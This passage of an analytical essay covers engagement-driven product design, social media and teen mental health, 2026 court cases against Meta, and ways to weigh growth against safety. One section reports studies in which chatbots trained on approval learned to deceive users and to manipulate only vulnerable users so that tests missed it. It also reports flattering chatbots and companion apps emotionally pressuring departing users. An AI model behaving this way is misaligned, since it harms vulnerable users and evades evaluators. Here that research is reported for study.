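These are predictions from a statistical model. Zielnicki and colleagues checked a related set of the model's predictions against a randomised experiment, and the two correlated at 0.86. They also found that recommendations work mainly by reaching the right people. Simply having a title on the home page explained 6.8% of the difference in viewing between people who received a recommendation and average users who didn't, while matching titles to people who would respond explained 41.9%. Most of the rest came from tastes people already had.

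All but one of the paper's authors worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the other had been a paid contractor. They decline to put a precise value on the benefit to users. That caution is justified, because a feed that matched Maya with clips she couldn't resist would also score well on targeting. But choosing a film for the evening involves more deliberation than letting the next clip play, so extra viewing on Netflix is probably better evidence of value than extra minutes on Tern. The Twitter audit also provides some evidence of a benefit, since people slightly preferred the ranked tweets when political and other tweets were counted together.

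### Chatbots trained on approval

Researchers can change a chatbot's reward signal and observe what the model learns. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage harmful choices when this earned better ratings. One told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week.

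The models still learned to manipulate when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, and they behaved normally with almost everyone else. Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. Suppose a manipulative reply raises the rating by 0.5 among susceptible users and lowers it by 0.3 among the others. Using it on everybody changes the average by

0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.3 = −0.284

so training would discourage it. But a model that can tell from the conversation who is susceptible gains 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and loses nothing. Training rewards that gain however small it is.

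An average satisfaction score would improve slightly, and a tester who wasn't susceptible to the manipulation would see nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed it too. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned to manipulate more subtly.

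The users were simulated, and the researchers had made some of them easy to manipulate, so the experiment shows what training on approval can produce but gives little evidence of how often it does so. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is evidence that training on ratings can lead a commercial model to flatter people, but not that the model singled out vulnerable users.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models that compete for an audience. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts, and simulated audiences chose between rival versions. Training on the winning texts improved the models' results, but it also increased behaviour that the researchers had told them to avoid. The largest results they highlight are these:

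| Task | Gain | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Winning votes | 4.9% larger vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Gaining engagement | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The last row means almost three times as much disinformation, though that could still be a small share of posts if there was little to begin with. Language models played the audience and judged which texts were deceptive. Real customers might punish a seller who lied to them, especially if they expected to buy again.

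Experiments show that at least some people reward a chatbot for bad advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 1,604 people consider personal conflicts with the help of either a flattering or a more balanced model. Those who got flattery became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and were more inclined to use the model again. Ratings and return visits would therefore have favoured the model that gave worse help. The study measured what people intended to do after brief exchanges, so it can't show whether any relationships suffered.

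In their month-long ChatGPT study, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology randomised whether people used text or voice and what they talked about, but not how long they talked. The study therefore can't settle whether heavy use makes people lonely.

### When users say goodbye

Farewells to companion apps offer a simple test, because the user has said they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps answered 1,200 farewells. In roughly two out of five cases, the chatbot used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as though it were physically holding them back. One app, designed for well-being, never did this, so a companion app can be built without it.

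The researchers then randomly varied the chatbot's reply to a goodbye in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as neutral ones. People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Engagement figures count messages from an angry user who is trying to leave the same way as messages from a contented one.

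Some of the tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company might notice this if it measured retention, but not if it measured only session length. The audit doesn't establish that any company trained its chatbots to use these tactics. The chatbots could have learned them from human conversation, since people sometimes plead with a friend to stay.

### Experiments on leaving social media

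Most experiments in the dispute over teenagers' mental health test the effects of using social media itself. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Meta's apps in a study called Project Mercury. Internal documents quoted in the school districts' brief show that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and told staff that media coverage of the company had biased the participants. Some employees disagreed, and one wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, has said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

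Stone's objection applies to every study of this kind, because participants know whether they have left Facebook and may report what they expect to feel. It was a better reason to improve the study's design than to end the work. Since Meta didn't publish the data, outsiders can't assess how serious the flaw was.

Academics ran a much larger deactivation trial during the 2020 election, also with Meta's cooperation. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) compared people paid to leave one of the apps for six weeks with people paid to leave for one week. About 35,000 people took part, all of them adults. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram effect seemed to come mostly from women under 25, although this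 was an exploratory result.

Reviews that combine smaller trials disagree. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who believe that social media has harmed teenagers, replied that very short trials mostly capture the discomfort of withdrawal, and that longer ones show a benefit. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) combined ten studies of complete abstinence from social media, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Burnell and colleagues (2025), who also included trials in which people cut down rather than quit, found a small improvement in well-being.

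Trials with people who are already struggling tend to find larger benefits. Davis and Goldfield asked Canadian students aged 17 to 25 with symptoms of distress to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. These students became less depressed and anxious than a comparison group. Fewer trials have studied younger teenagers. Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) had Danish families limit leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks. In this trial of 181 children and teenagers, behavioural and emotional difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation. That is a large effect, but the limit covered all leisure screen time, not social media alone, and the parents who reported the difficulties knew which group their children were in.

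In a 2023 report, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, reviewed the research on social media and teenagers' health. It concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that social media causes changes in teenagers' health across the whole population. The committee did not conclude that social media is safe, and it recommended better research and industry standards for design.

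### Why the New Mexico judge preferred the state's experts

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court had the National Academies report in evidence and noted the other explanations it lists for the decline in teenagers' mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation. The judge still found that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing cause of a youth mental health crisis in the state.

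The most detailed estimate came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science who testified for the state. He analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils, adjusted for the other influences that the survey recorded, and drew on the medical literature. He estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 who had at least one mental health concern would not have had one without social media. The figure was 26% for symptoms of depression and 40% for disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

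Epidemiologists call such a figure an attributable fraction. In its simplest form,

attributable fraction = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

where p is the share of people exposed and R is how many times as likely the exposed are to have the condition. If 80% of teenagers are exposed and R is 1.33, the fraction is about 21%. (These inputs are illustrative and are not Ward's.) The formula gives a causal answer only if exposure accounts for all of the extra risk. If half of it arises because unhappy teenagers turn to their phones, R falls to 1.165 and the fraction to about 12%. A survey taken at one time can't easily separate the two directions.

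Jean Twenge, a psychologist who also testified for the state, told the court that most studies following the same teenagers over time show social media use leading to depression, and that experiments in which people cut down on it confirm this. A child psychiatrist testified that social media played a significant part in the conditions of about 30% of the children her clinic treated.

Meta's experts Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi replied that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm. Justin McCrary, another Meta expert, criticised Ward's calculations. The judge found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete, and thought the other three experts' analysis was too restrictive and left out relevant evidence. The court preferred to consider the evidence as a whole, as the state's experts had done. It also noted that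 none of those three regularly treats patients, though that matters little to whether they can assess a scientific trial.

Part of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. A civil court doesn't require certainty, and this one treated something as a cause if it was a significant link in bringing about the harm, even in combination with other causes. Meta's experts could therefore be right that the science is not definitive, and the judge could still be right that social media probably contributes. The larger percentages are harder to defend. The deactivation trial found an improvement of about 0.05 SD. If a condition affects 20% of people, an improvement of that size would reduce that to roughly 18.6%, or 7% fewer cases, while Ward's estimate for depression is 26%. Some smaller trials have found larger effects, including Lambert and colleagues (2022), who reported a much larger improvement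 in depression after a one-week break from social media. Years of use in adolescence may also do more damage than a few weeks away from one app can undo. Ward's figure is therefore possible, but the largest trial gives it little support.

### Harm from use and harm from ranking

Even if social media harms teenagers, the ranking objective may not be the cause. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations as Facebook spread from one US college to another between 2004 and 2006. Facebook had not yet launched its News Feed, so engagement ranking can't explain the change. Braghieri and colleagues think students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which a chronological feed would also allow.

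In trials on adults, leaving Facebook or Instagram slightly improved people's emotional state, but changing the ranking had no detectable effect on well-being in either Gauthier and colleagues' trial or Stray and colleagues'. Because those two ranking trials studied adults and concerned political content, they provide little evidence about a 14-year-old girl whose feed fills with diet videos because she paused on one. Meta's test of hidden like counts is more relevant, since it changed one feature and reduced social comparison among teenagers, but like counts are part of the display, not the ranking.

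The New Mexico court relied on other evidence to link the harm to Meta's design. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could train its algorithms to optimise for safety, education or users' considered preferences instead, and measure value over longer periods than its usual short experiments cover. The judge also cites the US Surgeon General's 2026 warning on screen use, which lists endless scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic feeds as features that make harm more likely.

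The judge added that even without Ward's percentages, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep would be the "highly probable result" of features that quantify popularity and encourage use at all hours. This inference is strong for sleep, because a teenager answering notifications at 2 a.m. is losing sleep, but weaker for anxiety and depression. Ward's figures compare teenagers who use social media with those who don't, and the findings cite no trial in which teenagers used the same app with different ranking objectives.

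## Can a company pursue growth without trading safety away?

In August 2026 the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm told a Tennessee jury that Meta's efforts to protect children also protect its profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. If that were always true, Tern could keep its growth target and change nothing else, because a team that wanted more users would find that safer settings attracted them.

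Instagram's growth team predicted the opposite for private accounts. But that forecast may have been wrong, and a short A/B test can also be wrong, because people who dislike a product may take months to leave it. Testing the executive's claim therefore requires long experiments, and a few companies have published some.

### Fewer advertisements at Google

Google earns money when people click on the ads in its search results, so a short test will tend to favour showing more of them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), the Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe how they measured what happens later, once people have learned what to expect. Users who keep seeing poor ads may stop paying attention to any of them, which the researchers call "ads blindness".

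Running the test for longer doesn't work well, because the immediate effect of showing more advertisements is much bigger than the effect of learning, and it varies with the seasons and with other changes to the system. The researchers instead switched both groups to the same product and kept measuring. Suppose Tern shows one group three advertisements for every ten clips and another group two, then after three months shows both groups two. If the first group then taps on fewer advertisements than the second, the cause must be what its members learned in those three months. To follow the learning as it happened, Google also drew a new random group every day, gave it the changed version for that day only, and compared it with people who had used the changed version for weeks.

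*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that, across ten changes to Google's advertising system, users' willingness to click drifted towards a new level that depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. Google changed its advertising auction in 2011 to take account of this. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business. They suggest that other websites could do the same with a neutral or even positive effect on business.

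This is good evidence that a short test can make a product change look successful even when it wears out users. It is weaker evidence about safety. People can see that an advertisement is bad and stop clicking, so Google eventually loses revenue if it annoys them. But a 13-year-old who gets a message from an adult stranger may go on using the app as before, so the harm may not reduce the company's revenue.

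### Fewer notifications

Sigerson and colleagues report on a trial lasting more than a year in which Facebook sent one group only the notifications it judged relevant. The group's time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than the comparison group's. A launch review based on only the first few weeks of data might well have rejected the change.

Instagram found a way to send fewer notifications without losing engagement in the meantime. A simple system sends them to whoever is most likely to click. Suppose Maya clicks on 90% of Tern's notifications but would have opened the app on 88% of those evenings anyway, while another user clicks on 20% and would otherwise have come on 5%. The simple system chooses Maya, although the notification adds 2 percentage points to her chance of a visit and 15 to the other user's. Meta (2022) describes a model that estimates this difference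 and sends notifications where it is largest. Meta says the model substantially reduced the number sent, with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a later system, which favours variety, sends fewer notifications and gets a higher engagement rate. (The rate could rise simply because Instagram stopped sending the ones people ignored, so it doesn't show that total use held up.)

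Pestering people can also keep increasing usage. In an experiment at Pinterest, badges, the small counters on an app's icon, raised daily active users by 7% at first. The effect shrank to 2.5% in the long run but never turned negative. Users may have liked the badges, or they may have found them irritating and come back anyway, and the count of daily users would be the same in both cases.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

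Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence on feeds from a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. There is strong evidence that engagement ranking keeps people coming back. For example, Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. But many participants believed that adding signals of quality raises retention further. Quality here means a score that doesn't depend on who is looking, such as how likely an item is to be clickbait.

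In an experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality signals. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everybody else. The signals against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements mattered most. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos also led to a loss at first, with watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, but it eventually raised watch time.

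Platforms also use surveys about individual posts or videos. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were predicting how a user would answer a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and using the prediction in ranking. When Facebook used such predictions to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. The predictions are crude, though, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers.

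People also give negative feedback, for example by clicking the small "x" on a post. These clicks are rare, but Facebook trained a model on them to predict what others would dislike. Using the model in ranking cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10% and raised the share of posts that people called worth their time. Approval from people who usually disagree with each other is another useful signal. In a 2020 study of comments, Facebook found that content that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than content that engaged one side.

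Several platforms told the workshop that some of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. The case for quality signals is better documented, though most of the evidence concerns clickbait and similar material, which people resent after clicking.

### When the early result misleads

Sigerson and colleagues consulted experts, who thought effects rarely switch between positive and negative after a test ends. Microsoft's researchers once looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, but found none. Workshop participants named three exceptions: changes to content quality, games that press players for money until they quit, and some price tests.

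It is more common for an effect to keep its direction and change in size. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half its final effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, the share of it visible after t days is

share = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

which comes to 15% after one week, 28% after two and 88% after three months. A feature that will eventually drive away 1% of Tern's users looks nearly harmless after a week. So does a safety setting that will eventually cost Tern 1% of its users, which means that a longer test won't always help the case for safety.

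Published experiments are a skewed sample. The workshop's participants thought reversals get more attention than they deserve because they are interesting. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the effect is very large. If a safety setting sharply reduces use in its first two weeks, the company will probably cancel the test, and nobody will learn whether the loss would have shrunk.

On this evidence, the Instagram executive's claim holds best for harms that users notice and blame on the app, such as clickbait or pointless notifications. It is doubtful for harms that fall on a few people, because the total barely changes if they leave. It is hardest to believe when the harm is the use itself. If Maya's younger brother watches Tern until three in the morning, a setting that gets him to bed earlier will reduce his time on the app, and he may never value the app more for it.

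### When rivals don't follow

A company that restricts its product for safety before its competitors do may lose users to them. Suppose Tern would lose 6% of its teenage users if it alone shut them out after midnight, but only 4% if its rival did the same, because fewer would switch. Managers willing to lose 5% would accept a rule for both apps but refuse to act alone. Acting alone would also do less good, since teenagers who switched to the rival at midnight would still be awake.

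Meta used this argument when it settled with the states in August 2026, saying that it "cannot do it alone" and naming TikTok and YouTube. Under the terms described in China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026), Meta agreed to block teenagers from Facebook and Instagram between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent consents, and to limit them by default to two hours a day across its apps, not counting messages and long videos. If its competitors make equivalent commitments, the block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and the limit will fall to 60 minutes per app. About 30% of the settlement money also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social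 Media Settlement*).

These terms suggest that Meta can live with stricter limits if its rivals have them too. They don't show how many teenagers would switch, and Meta would benefit commercially from limits on TikTok even if few did. A company can also benefit from moving first. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms have reasons besides retention to care about quality, including advertisers, regulators and app stores.

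Where safety doesn't pay by itself, a company needs some other way to make it count in product decisions.

### Guardrails on harm

Companies can use guardrail metrics to protect people, just as they can use them to protect listening minutes or, as in Meta's scam enforcement, revenue. Tern could, for example, rule out any launch that causes more than a 2% increase in the share of users who are harassed.

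Whether a change passes a safety test can depend on whether the company must show that the change is safe or only that the test found no significant harm. Suppose harassment affects 1 user in 100, and a test with 100,000 people in each group finds a relative rise of 1%. The true rise could plausibly be as high as 8%. The change passes under the laxer rule because the increase isn't statistically significant. It fails under the rule that Schultzberg and colleagues describe, because Tern hasn't shown that the increase is below 2%. To give a harmless change an 80% chance of passing this stricter rule, Tern would need about 3 million people in each group, out of 10 million users in all. A company with too few users for this has to accept a wider margin or look for other evidence.

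It also helps to decide how much loss is acceptable before anyone has seen the result. Gwern, who publishes essays on a personal website, calculated that advertising revenue would justify losing at most about 3% of the site's traffic. A test that ran from January to October 2017 put the loss at 9.7%. Because the limit was already set, it was hard to argue that the loss was acceptable.

Facebook once imposed a guardrail of this kind on other companies. Its *Notifications API Update* (2012) required outside apps that sent a lot of notifications to get clicks on at least 17% of them. An app that fell below this in any week could lose the right to send notifications. Apps also had to stop notifying people who hadn't visited for 28 days. Facebook could be strict because the growth at stake was mostly that of other companies. When a company sets limits for its own teams, the people who choose the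 threshold usually also want the product to launch.

### What a cap on harm costs

Suppose Tern has three changes ready to launch, and measures harm by the number of users who report harassment. Launch A gives comments more weight in the ranking, which increases use by 0.6% and harm by 4%. Launch B makes videos load faster, which increases use by 0.3% without increasing harm. Launch C stops adult strangers from messaging teenagers, which reduces use by 0.2% and harm by 10%.

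Tern can treat the choice as a problem in constrained optimisation:

maximise Σ uᵢxᵢ subject to Σ hᵢxᵢ ≤ H

Here xᵢ is 1 if Tern ships launch i and 0 if it doesn't, uᵢ and hᵢ are the launch's effects on use and harm, and H is the largest rise in total harm that Tern will accept. Percentages this small can simply be added. With H set at zero, so that harm may not rise, the rules compare as follows:

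| Rule | Launches | Use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use target only | A and B | +0.9% | +4% |
| No single launch may raise harm | B and C | +0.1% | −10% |
| Total harm may not rise | A, B and C | +0.7% | −6% |

The cap on each launch allows C but doesn't require it, so a team with a use target would ship B and not C. Under the cap on the total, the same team has a reason to ship C, because C makes room under the cap for A.

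The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on harm, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, and to maximise

Σ uᵢxᵢ − λ(Σ hᵢxᵢ − H)

The multiplier λ is the amount of use Tern gives up for each unit of harm it avoids. A launch is worth shipping if uᵢ is greater than λhᵢ. Tern ships A and B if λ is below 0.02, all three launches if it is between 0.02 and 0.15, and only B and C if it is above 0.15. If use is measured in daily active users, Tern ships all three when it would give up between 2,000 and 15,000 of those users to prevent 1% of the harassment.

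Even if a company never writes down how much growth it will give up for safety, its decisions give some indication. When Instagram turned down private accounts in 2020, it declined to give up one monthly teenage user for about every 1,300 unwanted interactions prevented per year. For hidden like counts, Cunningham and colleagues supply the figure missing from the school districts' brief. An internal study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2%, with no effect on general well-being. Given the 0.29% fall in time spent, Instagram would have lost about 0.15% of time spent, plus some advertising revenue, for each 1% reduction in negative comparison. The two figures may come from different tests, and these losses may not have been the only reason Instagram shelved the plan. But a reviewer who saw this estimate could at least have argued about whether the losses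 were too high for the benefit.

A cap on the total lets a company offset one person's harm against another's, which is a serious weakness. Launch A's extra harassment might fall on women who post videos, while launch C protects teenagers. Tern would need separate caps for different groups and kinds of harm. For some harms, such as adults grooming children, it shouldn't accept any increase in exchange for more use. The sum may also be wrong if launches interact, as Instagram's changes to Reels did.

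### Who counts the harm

The arithmetic is only as accurate as the measure of harm, and the easiest measure is a count of what the company's own software detects. Suppose Tern's users send 1,000 harassing messages a day, and its software recognises the 300 that contain obvious abuse. After a launch, harassment rises to 1,200 messages a day, but users have learned to avoid the obvious words and the software recognises only 240. Tern's figures show harassment falling by 20%, although it has risen by 20%.

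Improving the software causes the opposite error. If it recognised 45% of the harassing messages instead of 30%, recorded harassment would rise by half even if the actual amount stayed the same. A team that has to keep the recorded number down would therefore have a reason not to improve the software.

Surveys avoid this problem because users report their own experiences. In its "tracking reach of integrity problems survey", or TRIPS, Meta asked users of Facebook and Instagram whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why software misses some of the problems such a survey finds: it makes mistakes, a platform may define harassment more narrowly than its users do, and the same message can be a joke from a friend or a threat from a former partner. Surveys can also measure how bad an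 experience was. In 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common.

Survey questions have to be specific. Ranking changes have typically moved broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most tests to detect. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but found it quite difficult to improve their general well-being. Even a specific question needs many answers. In Meta's 2021 survey, 13% of the youngest teenagers reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week. To detect a one-tenth drop in that figure, a company would need about 10,700 answers from each group in the test. If 1% of users replied, it would have to ask more than a million people per group.

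Surveys can also mislead, because people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Would this post make people angry?", and a company can choose the wording that gives the result it prefers. It can also define the problem badly from the start. A former Facebook safety executive testified in Tennessee that Meta's definition of "problematic use" is deficient and lacks data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*. Meta is contesting the state's claims.

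### Groups that miss the launches

A holdout group is a random set of users who don't receive new changes, so that a company can measure the combined effect of all its launches. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* studies advertising using a holdout group that Facebook maintains. If Tern kept 1% of its users on last year's app, it would have a holdout group of 100,000. If harassment affects 1 user in 100, comparing this group with everybody else could reveal a rise of about 9% or more. Fifty launches that each raised harassment by 0.2% would together raise it by about 10%, which the comparison could detect even though each increase is too small to find in a single test.

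A company can measure the harm from a product change, as well as its effect on use, by withholding the change from some people and surveying them alongside those who have it. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had gone six months without it, and found no difference in general well-being.

Holdouts take a lot of work to maintain, because engineers have to keep an old version of the product running. They measure the combined effect of many launches, so they can't show which launch was responsible. The people in them also share the app with everyone else. If a new ranking leads video-makers to post more insults, the holdout group sees those insults too, and the comparison will understate the harm.

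Such experiments also raise an ethical problem. The Facebook users in the group with fewer quality signals got a worse feed for two years so that the company could measure the signals' value. Few people would object to withholding protection against clickbait, but withholding protection against predators from a random group of children would be indefensible. A company could reduce the problem by giving every user the safety settings and withholding from some users only the changes meant to increase use.

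### A veto for safety staff

A company could also give its safety staff the power to stop a launch. OpenAI promised something close to this after overruling its testers in April 2025. A veto is useful when the evidence of harm is a warning that nobody has quantified yet.

But a veto only lets safety staff block changes, and at Instagram they mostly wanted to introduce them. It would not have helped the five teams that recommended private accounts in 2020, or the mental well-being team that wanted break reminders on by default. George Volichenko, the data scientist from the well-being team, also testified in Oakland that someone had told him the team existed mainly to protect Meta in upcoming lawsuits. He said his own observations supported this, including the team's limited power to act, according to ABC7's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). This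 is one former employee's account of a remark and his impressions. Mosseri told the same court that Instagram launches many safety features and tries to improve them over time.

A better rule for proposals like these would be to launch a safety setting once a test has shown that it works, unless a named executive refuses it and gives reasons in writing. "Leadership" refused private accounts without anyone being named, which this rule would prevent.

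Staff with veto power will block too much if they take the blame for every harm and get no credit for useful features. They will probably block too little if their promotion depends on the executive they overrule.

### Pay that doesn't depend on use

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests the simplest reform, which is to pay no bonus for growth when the company also needs careful work it can't measure. Wells Fargo did roughly this when it abolished sales goals for its branch staff. A technology company could do the same for the teams that control ranking and notifications, though employees who own shares would still gain from growth.

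Tern could instead keep the bonus and add a condition. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms already set some team goals over 6 to 12 months and measure them against a holdout group, and these goals sometimes cover quality as well as daily users. Tern might give the manager of its recommendations team the January bonus for adding 800,000 users only if a survey found no more harassment among people who received the year's launches than among those who didn't. This would give the manager a reason to support Launch C.

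The condition would need an independent measure of harassment. If the manager's team wrote the survey or ran the detection software, the bonus would encourage the team to find less harassment. Switching from one measure of use to another, such as from time spent to number of sessions, does much less to protect safety.

### Publishing the results

When a company publishes data, outsiders can check its account of itself, even if the company chose what to publish. Facebook released lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links during 2021 and 2022. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, found that between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic quality checks, for instance because the accounts behind them were anonymous or the material was copied from somewhere else.

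A company can also publish a true figure that misleads, as Meta did with break reminders. Outsiders can partly work around this by running their own surveys. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Neely Center at the University of Southern California has replicated many of the platforms' internal findings about bad experiences. If such surveys covered every large app, parents could compare the apps, and a company that moved first on safety might gain some users.

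Outsiders can't use surveys to determine which product change caused a problem, because only the company can randomly assign people to different versions of its app. They need the results of the company's own tests, including tests of safety settings it decided not to launch. An auditor with access to those records, such as the one Meta has agreed to pay for under its settlement, could at least confirm that the company hadn't published only the tests that made it look good.

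## What have courts and regulators done about engagement design?

Meta agreed to pay for an auditor only after dozens of states had sued it. Courts in Los Angeles, New Mexico and Oakland acted against the company in 2026, and European regulators challenged features such as infinite scroll. Most of these measures restrict a particular feature, limit teenagers' hours or make the company pay. Few affect the ranking objective, and the US orders don't limit Meta's growth targets.

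### Three cases in 2026

In March a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for negligent design and for not warning that children could be harmed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*. The plaintiff was the 20-year-old woman in whose case Goodrow had defended YouTube's billion-hour goal. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. YouTube has appealed, arguing that it isn't a social media platform. The award is tiny for companies this large and doesn't require them to change anything, but many other people have brought similar claims. Meta, Google and other social media companies settled a school district's claims in May.

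In March, in New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times by failing to tell young users accurately about the risks of its platforms. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. After hearing further evidence without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms the health and safety of a whole community. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, and to change its products in the state for five years. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal is over.

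The largest case ended in a consent judgment on 26 August, in the second week of the Oakland trial. Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories. Law360 reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pressed the lawyers on the deal's details before approving it the same day. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the product changes and ten years to pay. Meta denied the allegations.

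| What the measure acts on | New Mexico order | Consent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking objective | Unchanged, but Meta may not recommend teenagers' accounts to adults they aren't connected to | Unchanged, but teenagers can choose a non-personalised feed |
| Features | No notifications at night or in school hours; like counts hidden by default | Similar limits on notifications and like counts; no cosmetic-surgery filters |
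| Amount of use | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day by default; no access from midnight to 6 a.m. without a parent's consent; pauses at 60 and 90 minutes |
| Disclosure | Public reports to the court; information for users | An independent auditor whose reports are confidential |
| Price of harm | $375 million penalty and $567 million fund | $12 billion, and about $5 billion more if rivals follow |

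Three states stayed out of the consent judgment. New Mexico already had its own ruling, and Texas made a separate deal for $1 billion. Florida is still suing, and its attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts", according to Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*.

### Why the New Mexico judge left the algorithms alone

New Mexico had proved that engagement ranking harmed teenagers, but the judge refused its request to order changes to Meta's algorithms. He explains why in the last part of his judgment, and most of his reasoning would apply to other US courts.

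Meta had compared itself to a factory during the case, and the judge used the comparison to hold it liable. He wrote that Facebook and Instagram add to the "emissions" that endanger the community around them, and that a polluter is responsible for its share even if other factories pollute too. He also used the comparison to limit what he would order. He thought that controlling Meta's algorithms would be like putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution, and that making sign-up much harder for Meta's users alone might amount to closing the factory.

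He also thought that the state's requests would probably violate two federal protections. Section 230, a 1996 law, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post. The First Amendment prevents the government from restricting speech, including a private company's choices about what to publish, without a very strong justification.

Section 230 did not stop the state from winning, because the judge held that the claim concerned features Meta had designed rather than users' posts. He cited *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which a federal appeals court let a case proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. But he distinguished holding Meta responsible for the effects of its design from telling it how to arrange other people's posts, which requiring a new ranking formula would have done.

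The difference is hard to apply to an algorithm, because an argument that helps plaintiffs under Section 230 can hurt them under the First Amendment. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, which the judge also cited, TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died copying it. An appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't protect. But treating a feed as the company's own speech also strengthens the company's claim to First Amendment protection.

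In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that a platform engages in expression when it selects posts according to its own content standards, but did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A pure engagement formula looks much like such a feed. A company that defends its ranking by saying it gives people what they respond to may therefore weaken its constitutional defence. Real feeds are more mixed, since Facebook and YouTube also demote material they consider harmful.

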